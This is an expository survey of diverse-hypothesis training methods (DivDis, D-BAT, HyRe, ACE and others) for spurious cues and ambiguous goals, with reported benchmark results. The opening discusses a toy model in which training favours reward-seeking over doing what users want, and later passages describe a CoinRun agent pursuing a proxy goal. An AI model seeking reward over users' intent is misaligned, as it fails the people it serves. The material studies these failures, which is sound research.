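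The result depends on the toy model's assumption that reasoning about reward gives an early advantage and transfers well. The model also divides all behaviour into reward-seeking and everything else, and the essay warns against taking its details seriously. One reader commented that arithmetic also generalises widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same could be true of an intention to do what the user asked. Varied training would then favour both this intention and reward-seeking over narrow tricks, and which of the two won would depend on how often the graders rewarded something that users did not want.

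Højmark and colleagues' trend is consistent with the toy model's prediction but doesn't test it, because they followed one run over time and did not vary the number of environments. A direct test would train copies of one model on either few or many kinds of task, with equal compute and several seeds for each, and compare their final Δ. Varying the graders' accuracy as well would show how much of any difference comes from grading errors.

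## How diverse-hypothesis training works and what its authors report

Changing the random seed often fails to produce hypotheses that disagree about the right things. Diverse-hypothesis training instead adds a measure of the difference between hypotheses to the training objective. The main methods define this difference in different ways, and the definition largely determines which second hypothesis a learner finds.

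### Why an ordinary ensemble is not enough

Models in an ordinary ensemble, trained separately on the same data, can all rely on the same simple cue. Lee and colleagues measured this while testing DivDis, their method from *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They removed the Waterbirds training pictures in which the bird and the background conflict, leaving only waterbirds over water and landbirds over land.

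An ensemble of two ordinary networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using labelled pictures from the new data to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis, also with two hypotheses, reached 82.4%. Picking a network this way can only select a rule that one of them has already learned, and evidently neither ordinary network had learned a good rule based on the bird.

### Penalising models that respond to the same features

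*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), by Damien Teney and three colleagues, describes an early attempt to make models rely on different features. The method trains a set of similar models and penalizes them for having aligned input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its score would change if each input feature changed slightly, so two models with aligned gradients respond to the same features.

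Suppose, for example, that a picture of an animal consists of two numbers: b is +1 for a grass background and −1 for sand, and a is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. In the training pictures, cows always stand on grass and camels on sand, so a and b are always equal. One model computes the score 3b and another computes 3a. Both give +3 to every training cow and −3 to every training camel, so their answers on those pictures can't distinguish them. But their gradients with respect to (b, a) are (3, 0) and (0, 3), which have a dot product of 0, whereas the gradients of two copies of the background model have a dot product of 9. A penalty on the dot product therefore favours the pair that uses both cues.

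This penalty needs no images beyond the training set. It doesn't determine which model is right, so choosing one requires a separate step that uses outside information.

However, two models could satisfy the gradient penalty without learning different features, for example by responding to different patches of the same grass. Teney's team also applied the penalty to features from a fixed, pretrained network. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) point out that models built on such a network can't use any feature it has already discarded. They add that their own method needs far fewer models. Lee and colleagues tried the gradient penalty on the fully correlated Waterbirds pictures and got a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, no better than the ordinary ensemble. They used only two models, though, which makes this a weak test of a method meant for larger sets.

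### DivDis: two heads with independent answers

DivDis uses unlabelled pictures from the setting where the model will work. In Lee and colleagues' example, the labelled pictures again show cows on grass and camels on sand, but some of the unlabelled ones show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. These mismatched pictures show where a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background give different answers, but without labels they can't show which rule the trainer meant.

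The method trains one network with shared early layers and several output heads, usually two. It works in three steps:

1. Each head learns to predict the labels of the labelled pictures.
2. At the same time, training pushes the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures towards statistical independence.
3. A person labels a few pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the algorithm keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

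The first two steps minimise the loss

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)),

where the middle sum covers every pair of different heads. L(fᵢ) is head i's error on the labelled pictures, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the other terms. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. In bits, it is

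I(fᵢ; fⱼ) = Σ p(u, v) log₂ [p(u, v) / (p(u)p(v))],

where p(u, v) is the share of pictures for which head i answers u and head j answers v, and the sum covers every combination of answers.

The table compares a head that classifies by animal with three heads it could be paired with, assuming the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled pictures.

| Picture | Animal head | Background head | Second animal head | Opposite of the animal head |
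|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | camel | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | cow |
| Information shared with the animal head | | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When the animal head is paired with the background head, each of the four pairs of answers occurs on a quarter of the pictures. Each head answers "cow" half the time, so p(u)p(v) is also a quarter, every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0, and the heads share no information. With a second animal head, only two pairs of answers occur, each on half the pictures. Each pair contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit, for a total of 1 bit. The opposite head gives the same total because each head's answer still determines the other's.

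This is why DivDis rewards independence between heads rather than maximum disagreement. The opposite head disagrees with the animal head on every unlabelled picture, but it uses the same feature. It could still fit the training labels if the unlabelled pictures looked different, for example because they came from another camera, since it could label pictures from the old camera correctly and those from the new one incorrectly. A method that rewarded only disagreement would favour it over the background head.

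The last term of the loss prevents another useless solution, in which a head answers "cow" for every unlabelled picture. Such a head would share 0 bits with any partner, because a constant answer carries no information about the partner's answers. The term penalises a head if the overall proportions of its answers differ from an expected distribution p(y), such as the proportions in the labelled data.

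DivDis ranks pictures for labelling by the total difference between the heads' predictions, so a cow on sand ranks high and a cow on grass ranks low. If a person labels the cow on sand "cow", the animal head is right and the background head is wrong, so that one label is enough to choose between them. Pictures chosen at random would also work, but in this example half of them would not distinguish the heads. Lee and colleagues also suggest showing a person the image region each head relies on and letting the person choose, which requires no new labels.

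Like DivDis, a KWIK learner requests labels for inputs on which its hypotheses disagree, but it keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. DivDis keeps only two, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence that their prediction is correct. In a toy problem with two input features, twenty linear heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries consistent with the data, but a large network can represent far more rules.

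### What DivDis achieved

On the fully correlated Waterbirds pictures, DivDis had higher worst-group accuracy with 4 labels from the new data than two other methods had with 128. One of those methods added the labelled pictures to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain the last layer. Only DivDis also used unlabelled pictures, which came from a validation set where bird and background often conflict. The result shows that suitable unlabelled pictures can replace many labels, but not that DivDis learns more from the same data.

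Lee and colleagues also tested the standard Waterbirds data and CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces. Each method has settings to choose, such as λ₁ and λ₂. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy, unlike average accuracy, requires labels for the spurious cue. The table compares DivDis with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong.

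| Worst-group accuracy | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, settings chosen with cue labels | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds, settings chosen without them | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, settings chosen with cue labels | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA, settings chosen without them | 40.6% | 55.0% |

Without cue labels, DivDis gained 18.5 points on Waterbirds. This comparison is the closest to MIRI's problem, in which nobody has yet identified the cue. With cue labels, DivDis had no advantage on Waterbirds and was far behind on CelebA. Even its better CelebA result is poor, since random guessing between two answers would give 50%.

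Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits above vehicles, with the vehicle as the intended cue. When digit and vehicle always matched in training, earlier methods did no better than chance on pictures with mixed pairings, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. On one training picture, one head relied on the region with the digit and the other on the region with the vehicle. A single label was enough to choose between the heads.

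Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images, is a more realistic test because nobody added its cues on purpose. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. Each DivDis training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

### D-BAT: a second model that disagrees with the first

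*Agree to Disagree* introduces D-BAT ("Diversity-By-disAgreement Training"), which trains models in sequence. The first learns normally. The second learns to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled new data, and any later model must disagree with all the earlier ones. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea of blanking out the learned concept and training again, except that the second model may still use the first concept if it can satisfy the loss that way.

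Pagliardini and colleagues justify the method with a worst-case argument. They assume that at least one rule is right on both the training data and the new data. That rule is unknown, but it must fit the training data, so the first model's error on the new data can't exceed its disagreement with the fitting rule that differs from it most. If that most different rule disagrees with the first model on 40% of the new pictures, the first model is wrong on at most 40% of them. The second model is trained to find this rule, which requires no labels for the new pictures. Training only approximates the rule, so the measured disagreement is an estimate of the maximum error, not a guarantee.

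For a task with two classes, 0 and 1, the second model h₂ minimises

(1/N) [Σ L(h₂(x), y) + α Σ A(x̃)],

where N is the number of training examples, the first sum covers the labelled examples, the second covers the new unlabelled ones, and α sets the weight on disagreement. The agreement penalty is

A(x̃) = −log[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0 for the new picture x̃, and the other terms are defined in the same way. The expression inside the brackets is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

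Suppose the first model has learned to classify by background and gives a cow on sand a 90% chance of being a camel. If the second model also gives "camel" a 90% chance, the chance of different answers is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the penalty is about 1.7. If the second model gives "cow" a 90% chance instead, the chance of different answers rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to about 0.2. The second model must still classify a cow on grass as a cow in the labelled pictures. The simplest way to do both may be to learn to recognise the animal.

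Pagliardini and colleagues analyse a simplified case with two cues, such as colour and shape, that predict the label equally well in training. They prove that if the first model uses only colour, and the new data contain the cues in different combinations, the best second model uses only shape. They originally trained both models at once, but this was unstable, so they switched to training them in sequence.

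D-BAT rewards the second model for disagreeing with the first on the new pictures. If these are easy to tell from the old ones, the second model can simply reverse the first model's answers on them, which DivDis prevents by rewarding independence instead. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce useful diversity when telling the two data sets apart is easier than learning another feature.

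DivDis would have the opposite problem if the unlabelled pictures showed only cows on sand and camels on grass. The animal and background heads would then give opposite answers every time, so DivDis would penalise this useful pair by a full bit, while D-BAT would reward it. The two losses therefore suit different kinds of unlabelled data, and Benoit and colleagues later tested this dependence.

### What D-BAT achieved

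The table gives test accuracy for one ordinary model and for the better of two D-BAT models, chosen by validation accuracy. In the first two rows, the digit and the picture below it always matched in training, and the test labels followed the lower picture.

| Test | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
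| Digit above vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

On handwritten digits whose colour revealed the label in training, D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2%. The Waterbirds figures are not worst-group accuracies, so ordinary training looks better here than in the earlier experiments. On Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects in several styles, a single D-BAT model gained less than one percentage point of accuracy or nothing.

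The last column matters most when a learner's future inputs are unknown. In the vehicle test, Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the unlabelled images of cars and trucks with images of other subjects, such as frogs and cats. Accuracy was still above chance, but most of the gain disappeared. On Camelyon17, unlabelled images from a different hospital preserved about two-thirds of the gain.

D-BAT also made ensembles less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained groups of four models on five classes of small photographs, then showed them photographs from a different collection. Ordinary ensembles gave many of these a probability above 0.9 for one of the five classes, while most of the D-BAT probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar pictures fell only from 92% to 91.2%. This is directly relevant to MIRI's problem because a system could consult a person when its confidence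 is low. However, the researchers had already trained the D-BAT models to disagree on other photographs from outside the five classes.

### Concept extrapolation and the HappyFaces benchmark

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the company Aligned AI, arrived at a similar method through work on AI alignment. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP, he describes *model splintering*, which happens when the features that define a goal no longer occur together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the goal sensibly to such a situation.

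Armstrong's examples come from physics and morality as well as machine learning. Relativity changed the Newtonian concept of energy, but physicists could identify a clear successor to it. The old idea of temperature has at least two successors, one in physics and one in the study of how warmth feels. Concepts with several successors are harder for a learner, because even a perfect list of hypotheses might not contain one that is uniquely right. Armstrong says that no theory shows that extrapolating human values must succeed or must fail, and he regards the question as mainly experimental.

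Armstrong also discusses a version of the smiling-doll problem, in which an AI trained on videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, since "videos of happy people" describes its training data perfectly. He believes "actual happy people" would be fairly easy to find as the next hypothesis if the system has a good model of the world, but says he hasn't proved this.

The HappyFaces benchmark is a small test of the same ability. Each picture shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures, the word always matches the expression. The unlabelled set also contains conflicting pictures, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The labels don't show whether the trainer wanted to classify the expression or the word, so an algorithm has to produce a classifier for each. A person can then choose between them with a single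 answer.

The score averages performance over all four combinations of face and word. Two copies of a word classifier would get every word and half the expressions right, for an average of 75%, so only scores above 75% count as progress. The benchmark also varies the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled pictures in which word and expression conflict. DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of about 50%, as would be expected from a loss that penalises information shared between classifiers. The two correct classifiers share no information at 50% but about 0.53 bits at 10%, where the loss therefore penalises the correct pair.

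Armstrong's more general point, according to AXRP, is that the unlabelled data determine which features give conflicting predictions. His example uses labelled pictures of either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. Every curve of each digit predicts the label, so the pictures contain hundreds of usable features, though people notice two, the upper digit and the lower digit. Those two are the useful hypotheses if the unlabelled pictures pair a zero with a one. If the unlabelled pictures mix the left and right halves of digits, other hypotheses become useful. Armstrong also says that asking for exactly two classifiers reflects a human judgement about which features matter. Even in this benchmark, then, people have partly identified the ambiguity themselves.

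### ACE and the moved coin

Aligned AI then applied its method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), to the game in which agents learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. *CoinRun*, by Armstrong and four co-authors, describes the procedure:

1. An agent trains on the ordinary levels.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and records the first 50 time steps of each. It receives no reward information there.
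3. ACE compares these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produces two candidate reward functions. One rewards reaching the right-hand end and the other rewards getting the coin.
4. A person sees one typical high-reward image for each candidate and picks the right one. This is one bit of information.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on levels with a moved coin, using the chosen reward function in place of the game's own reward.

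The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels. They also tested a "prudent" agent that skips the question and maximises the average of the two candidate rewards.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| ACE, after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |
| Prudent ACE, with no feedback | 65.42% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Always moving or jumping right | 55.50% |

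Gameplay videos and images support the claim that ACE changed the agent's goal. In one level, the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper doesn't compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in levels with a moved coin, so it is unclear how many misses come from poor play and how many from a poor estimate of the reward.

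This experiment comes closest of these to what Soares and Fallenstein asked for, and the paper cites their agenda. The system finds a dimension that its training left ambiguous, produces a query that people can understand, and needs only one answer. The prudent agent also provides a way to act before the question is answered, although compromising between two goals is sensible only when neither is dangerous.

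The evidence for ACE is still limited. The experiment covers one game with one known ambiguity, and the algorithm is proprietary. The paper describes ACE's inputs and outputs but not how it forms the two reward functions, so other researchers can't tell how much it depends on features of this game. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2023) reported that a patent was pending. Armstrong told him that ACE had made good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted it to recognise the right objective at the first unfamiliar case, an ability needed by any system that could do harm in its first few unfamiliar situations.

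### Reweighting many heads for one user

Two of the DivDis researchers, Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, later worked on ambiguity in reward models. People disagree about what makes a good answer, so a reward model trained on everyone's preferences together may not suit any particular user. HyRe, the method in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), puts 100 small heads on one network and uses a few of the user's own choices to weight each head.

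The weight of head k is

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ),

where Lₖ is the number of mistakes that head made on the user's examples. After five examples, a head with no mistakes counts about 20 times as much as a head with three, since e³ ≈ 20. Unlike DivDis, HyRe usually keeps a mixture of heads, so a single mislabelled example can't eliminate one.

The team reports a 20% improvement in accuracy across 32 sets of preferences. The gains on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were much smaller:

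| RewardBench accuracy | Original model | All heads weighted equally | 5 examples per data set | 10 examples per data set | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

The researchers used the test answers to find the best possible weights, so no real user could obtain these weights. The weights do show that there were better combinations of the heads than could be identified from ten examples.

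HyRe's heads differ because each has a fixed, randomly initialised network added to its output. No term in the loss makes them disagree, and the team says it cannot guarantee in general that they will stay different. HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally on four tests with other kinds of distribution shift, which used online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The researchers suggest that none of the heads had learned the behaviour those tests required. An ordinary ensemble has the same weakness on fully correlated Waterbirds pictures, where choosing between its members hardly helped.

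### Listing every good decision tree

For simple models, a computer can list all the good hypotheses and so avoid missing one by chance. In *REALITrees*, Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) do this for small decision trees, which classify a case through a short series of yes-or-no questions. They score each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for every leaf (a final answer at the end of a branch), and keep every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the lowest score.

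Suppose the best tree has a 10% error rate and five leaves, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, so its score is 0.15. With ε = 0.1, the committee includes every tree that scores 0.165 or less. A tree with the same error rate qualifies with six leaves but not with seven. Trees with lower scores get more weight in the vote. The learner gets the label of the case on which the weighted vote is most evenly split, rebuilds the whole committee, and repeats the process.

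On 20 real data sets, the method often reached 70% of the possible improvement with less than half the labels that random selection needed. Ordinary committees built from random forests were less reliable, and sometimes needed more than twice as many labels as random selection. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to random forests hiding some of the data or features from each tree to create variety, which can make a tree miss the important features by accident.

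A complete list of one kind of rule doesn't help if the right rule is of another kind. When the researchers generated labels from a linear rule that small trees can't represent well, choosing cases by committee disagreement did worse than choosing them at random, though the shortfall was smaller for their method than for random forests. The method removes chance from the search but keeps a simplicity bias, because its leaf penalty excludes sound rules that are too complex.

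### Putting the hypothesis into words

Training a neural network head doesn't produce a description of the rule it has learned. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes MD-PEEL, a system that puts possible shortcuts into words and tests them by editing pictures. For each class, it collects held-out pictures that a network gets wrong or barely gets right, along with the training pictures that the network classifies correctly and most confidently. One AI model captions both groups, and a language model turns significant differences between the groups' captions into hypotheses about the context, such as "lush, tropical background", discarding those about the object itself.

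An editing step then adds or removes the suspected cue. If this changes the network's score more than an irrelevant edit does, the system treats the cue as a shortcut. It then retrains the network on edited pictures with their original labels, so that the cue no longer predicts the answer.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car.

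| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Last-layer retraining with group labels | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| MD-PEEL with exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | not available |
| MD-PEEL with generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

With exact edits, MD-PEEL did better than last-layer retraining without needing anyone to label the groups. But those edits came from a library built for the benchmarks, so the language model only had to match its hypothesis to an operation such as replacing the background. With generated edits, the system usually identified the shortcut but often failed to remove it. Only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the background to the other type. In CelebA, the system named gender as the shortcut but produced no edits that helped.

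The system also wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo hypotheses when its tests used the original design's irrelevant edits, such as small changes to pixels. The false confirmations fell to zero when Alavi instead compared each edit with another of the same kind, such as replacing one water background with another. He made this change after seeing the first results, so it still needs testing on new data.

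A person could read and answer MD-PEEL's output, which makes it much more useful than Yudkowsky's grey pixel fields, but the method has no step in which a person does so. Instead, the language model discards hypotheses about the object and treats the context as irrelevant, a decision MIRI wanted to leave to a person. That works for birds, whose species doesn't depend on the background, but it would be wrong for a task in which the trainer meant the background.

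## Independent tests and limits of diverse-hypothesis training

Most of the evidence for DivDis and D-BAT comes from their inventors. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran the published code of both methods while varying the unlabelled data, the network and the number of hypotheses. They assumed that the best hypothesis is always chosen, so any shortfall in their results comes from the hypotheses themselves rather than the choice between them.

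### The spurious ratio

The *spurious ratio* r is the share of a data set on which the spurious rule h gives the same answer as the true rule h*:

r = P(h(x) = h*(x)).

If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, r is 1, and if the backgrounds are all swapped, r is 0. At 0.5, the background gives no information about the animal. The mix rate in the HappyFaces benchmark is 1 − r.

D-BAT and DivDis need different ratios in their unlabelled data, because D-BAT rewards disagreement between models and DivDis rewards independence. If the first model classifies by background, a second model that classifies by animal disagrees with it on a fraction 1 − r of the unlabelled pictures. This second model is therefore ideal for D-BAT when r = 0, and for DivDis when r = 0.5 if the two answers are equally common.

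Benoit and colleagues prove this for a task with points in a square. The true rule assigns the right half to class 1, and the spurious rule assigns the lower half to class 1. The training points lie only in the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two rules agree. The candidate models are straight boundaries through the centre, and the first model has learned the spurious rule. D-BAT's second model is the true rule when r = 0, but when r = 0.5 it is the spurious rule with its classes swapped, which gets every training point wrong. If both models are fully confident, the penalty for agreeing on even one unlabelled point becomes infinite and outweighs the training labels.

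For DivDis, the researchers analysed a version that trains its hypotheses one after another, as D-BAT does, so that only the loss differs. The second boundary lies at an angle of

β(r) = 90° − arctan[(1 − 2r)/(1 − r)]

to the horizontal. The correct angle is 90°, which the formula gives only at r = 0.5. At r = 0.25 the angle is about 56°, and at r = 0 it is 45°, a diagonal that misclassifies a quarter of the square.

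The same pattern appeared in pictures of digits above either vehicles or clothing. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other ratios. Both methods dropped to chance as the ratio approached 1, because the unlabelled pictures then contained nothing to separate the two rules. Adjusting the weight on diversity did not recover the lost accuracy.

On photographs of celebrities, where gender predicted hair colour perfectly in training, the exact ratio mattered much less:

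| Average accuracy on hair colour | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, trained in sequence | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method still did best at its predicted ratio, but only by one or two points. Including some mismatched faces in the unlabelled data improved results by about ten points.

Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and mixing the two losses accordingly. The ratio is hard to estimate without knowing what the spurious cue is. One could instead label a random sample of the new data and measure a first model's accuracy on it, which equals the spurious ratio if the model relies entirely on the cue. A hundred labels would give the ratio to within about ten percentage points. But DivDis is attractive largely because it needs only a handful of labels, and a hundred would already be enough to show that the first model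 fails.

Another response is to generate the unlabelled images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) describes ensembles whose members are trained to make different predictions on images from a generative model. Several members relied much less on the dominant cue, and some used another instead, such as the size of a symbol or the age of a face. This removes the need to collect new data, but the generator has to produce images in which the cues do not vary together.

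### Seven different answers, none better than chance

Benoit and colleagues use a construction from coding theory to prove that diversity alone guarantees nothing, even with ideal unlabelled data. Four new examples are enough to show how the construction works.

Suppose each example belongs to class 0 or class 1, and the true labels are 0000. A large network can fit the training data and still label the new examples in any of 16 ways. Take the seven other labellings with an even number of 1s:

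0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111.

Suppose the correct labels for four examples are 0000, and the hypotheses produce seven other labellings: 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111. Any two of these differ in an even number of places, and therefore in at least two, so they agree on at most half the examples. By the standard of either method, this is a very diverse set. Yet the first six labellings each get two of the four examples right, no better than guessing, and 1111 gets none right, so even choosing the best of the seven with perfect information gives only 50% accuracy.

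The same construction works for any true labelling. If the truth were 0010 instead of 0000, flipping the third digit of every string would leave all the agreements unchanged and produce seven equally useless candidates. The construction also extends to 8, 16, 32 examples and so on, with n examples giving 2n − 1 hypotheses. With 1,024 new examples, there are 2,047 diverse hypotheses that do no better than chance. Trying every labelling is also infeasible, because 100 examples allow about 10³⁰ of them.

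The proof shows that such a set exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Real networks are strongly biased towards some labellings, and finding the right candidate depends on that bias. To measure its strength, Benoit and colleagues used an *agreement score*. They trained two fresh networks on a hypothesis's labels, from different starting points, and measured how often their predictions matched on new pictures. Labellings that fit the networks' bias produce high agreement.

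One test used a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, with a perfect shortcut in the training set. Labelings of new pictures were scored by how naturally they come to a network. Random labels scored 0.63, and the true labels scored 0.83. The hypotheses found by D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they were far from random, but their accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%, when guessing would give 50%. The methods had found such natural patterns, but these had little to do with the categories people had in mind. A learner could therefore fill its list with sensible-looking hypotheses and still lack the one its trainer meant, which is a more realistic worry than the seven strings.

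### How much depends on the network

If the right candidate comes from the network's inductive biases, changing the network should change the result. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the fully correlated Waterbirds images for six of the ten starting networks that Benoit and colleagues tried. Vision transformers are a newer type of image network than ResNet-50.

| Starting network | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
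|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels (Dino) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

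With the right starting network, D-BAT and DivDis both more than double the accuracy of ordinary training, which is good independent support for their inventors' claims. Without pretraining, neither method produces a classifier that is close to usable. Replacing the best starting network with the second best lowers accuracy by 10.5 points for D-BAT and 21.1 points for DivDis.

No single pretrained network was best on every dataset. With the vision transformer pretrained with labels, DivDis did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds, but the same network was the best choice for both methods on Office-Home, the collection of everyday objects. Accuracy on ImageNet did not identify the best network either, since the network that scored highest there did not come first in any of the four comparisons. An engineer would have to try several networks and check each against labelled examples from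 the new setting.

Adding hypotheses did not help, even though a longer list has more chances to include the right rule. With its second-best network, D-BAT's best hypothesis scored 57.1% whether the list had two, three, four or five models, because the third, fourth and fifth scored only about 45%. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and its accuracy fell with as many as 64 heads. The researchers suspect that training handles the diversity term badly when the term averages over so many pairs of heads (64 heads make 2,016 pairs), so a better way of combining the pairs might help.

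In one experiment, they reversed the ranking of two networks by changing only the unlabelled data. The task was to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into two groups of five classes. One network was a ResNet-18, and the other was a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in treatment of images. For each network, the researchers had an artificial labelling that it learned more readily than the true one. They kept only training pictures on which both artificial labellings matched the true one, so each network could fit the training data with its own shortcut. Then they made two sets of unlabelled pictures and ran D-BAT with each.

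| Unlabelled pictures | Multilayer perceptron | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron's shortcut always wrong, ResNet's wrong half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's shortcut always wrong, perceptron's wrong half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model adopts the shortcut that its network learns most easily. Its second model learns the correct rule only if that shortcut is wrong throughout the unlabelled data, which is the r = 0 condition. The same set of unlabelled pictures can therefore have the ideal ratio for one network and a bad one for another. With a vision transformer in place of the perceptron, the ranking also reversed, though by less. This was a deliberate attack built with full knowledge of both networks, and such clean reversals are unlikely to happen by accident. Still, a test of D-BAT with one network is weak evidence of how it would perform with another.

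### A test with a thousand classes

Those experiments used small networks or small data sets. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training pictures, in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. They trained ensembles of five models and counted how many different answers the five gave to each picture, from one (all the same) to five. On slightly damaged ImageNet pictures, DivDis and D-BAT both averaged 1.04, although they are designed to create disagreement, while five ordinary models trained with different settings averaged 1.11.

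Accuracy followed the same order. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects, the five ordinary models combined scored 46.5%, D-BAT 45.2% and DivDis 41.8%, even though the two diverse methods had used unlabelled pictures from ImageNet-R. A single model scored 44.7%.

These results are not conclusive. Rubinstein and colleagues reimplemented the methods as baselines for their own method, and they trained only the last two layers and kept the rest of the network frozen. They also trained D-BAT's models in parallel, although its inventors had found parallel training unstable. Freezing the network may have hurt both methods' performance, but many people would adapt a large model this way, because the computation needed to compare every pair of models grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five models to 1,225 with fifty.

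Their own method drops the unlabelled data and trains the models to disagree on training pictures that are hard for the ensemble. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-R to 48.7%. Because the method can't use a conflict that never occurs in the training pictures, it is better suited to data with a few mismatched examples than to data with none.

The team also used disagreement to detect unfamiliar pictures, which is closer to what MIRI wanted. They measured success by AUC, here the chance that an unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a familiar one. For photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, their diverse ensemble reached 0.941, while ordinary models with varied settings reached 0.923 using only the confidence of their averaged answer. For slightly damaged pictures, the figures were 0.681 and 0.642. But the ensemble that did best on the damaged pictures gave five different answers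 to practically every picture, familiar or not, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 1.0%. An engineer could run it as a separate alarm beside an accurate classifier, but an alarm with an AUC of 0.681 would either miss many damaged pictures or flag many undamaged ones.

### Disagreement far from the training data

A learner that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree needs them to disagree more where its errors are larger. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this for world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions. Five copies of one model, trained from different seeds, predicted the movements of a simulated running cheetah. When the actions came from a policy for the task, and so resembled the training data, disagreement between the copies ranked the errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.678. When the actions were random, which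 put the models in unfamiliar situations where a warning would be most useful, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero.

But this doesn't happen to every model. In two other families of world model, tested over a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations, the correlations were 0.776 and 0.417. Vakalis also added a measure of how far each case lay from the training data, which improved the ranking slightly in the first family and worsened it slightly in the other two. Raw disagreement is therefore the better default, but users need to check how far from the training data it works for each model. All these results come from one simulated task and from copies that differ only by seed.

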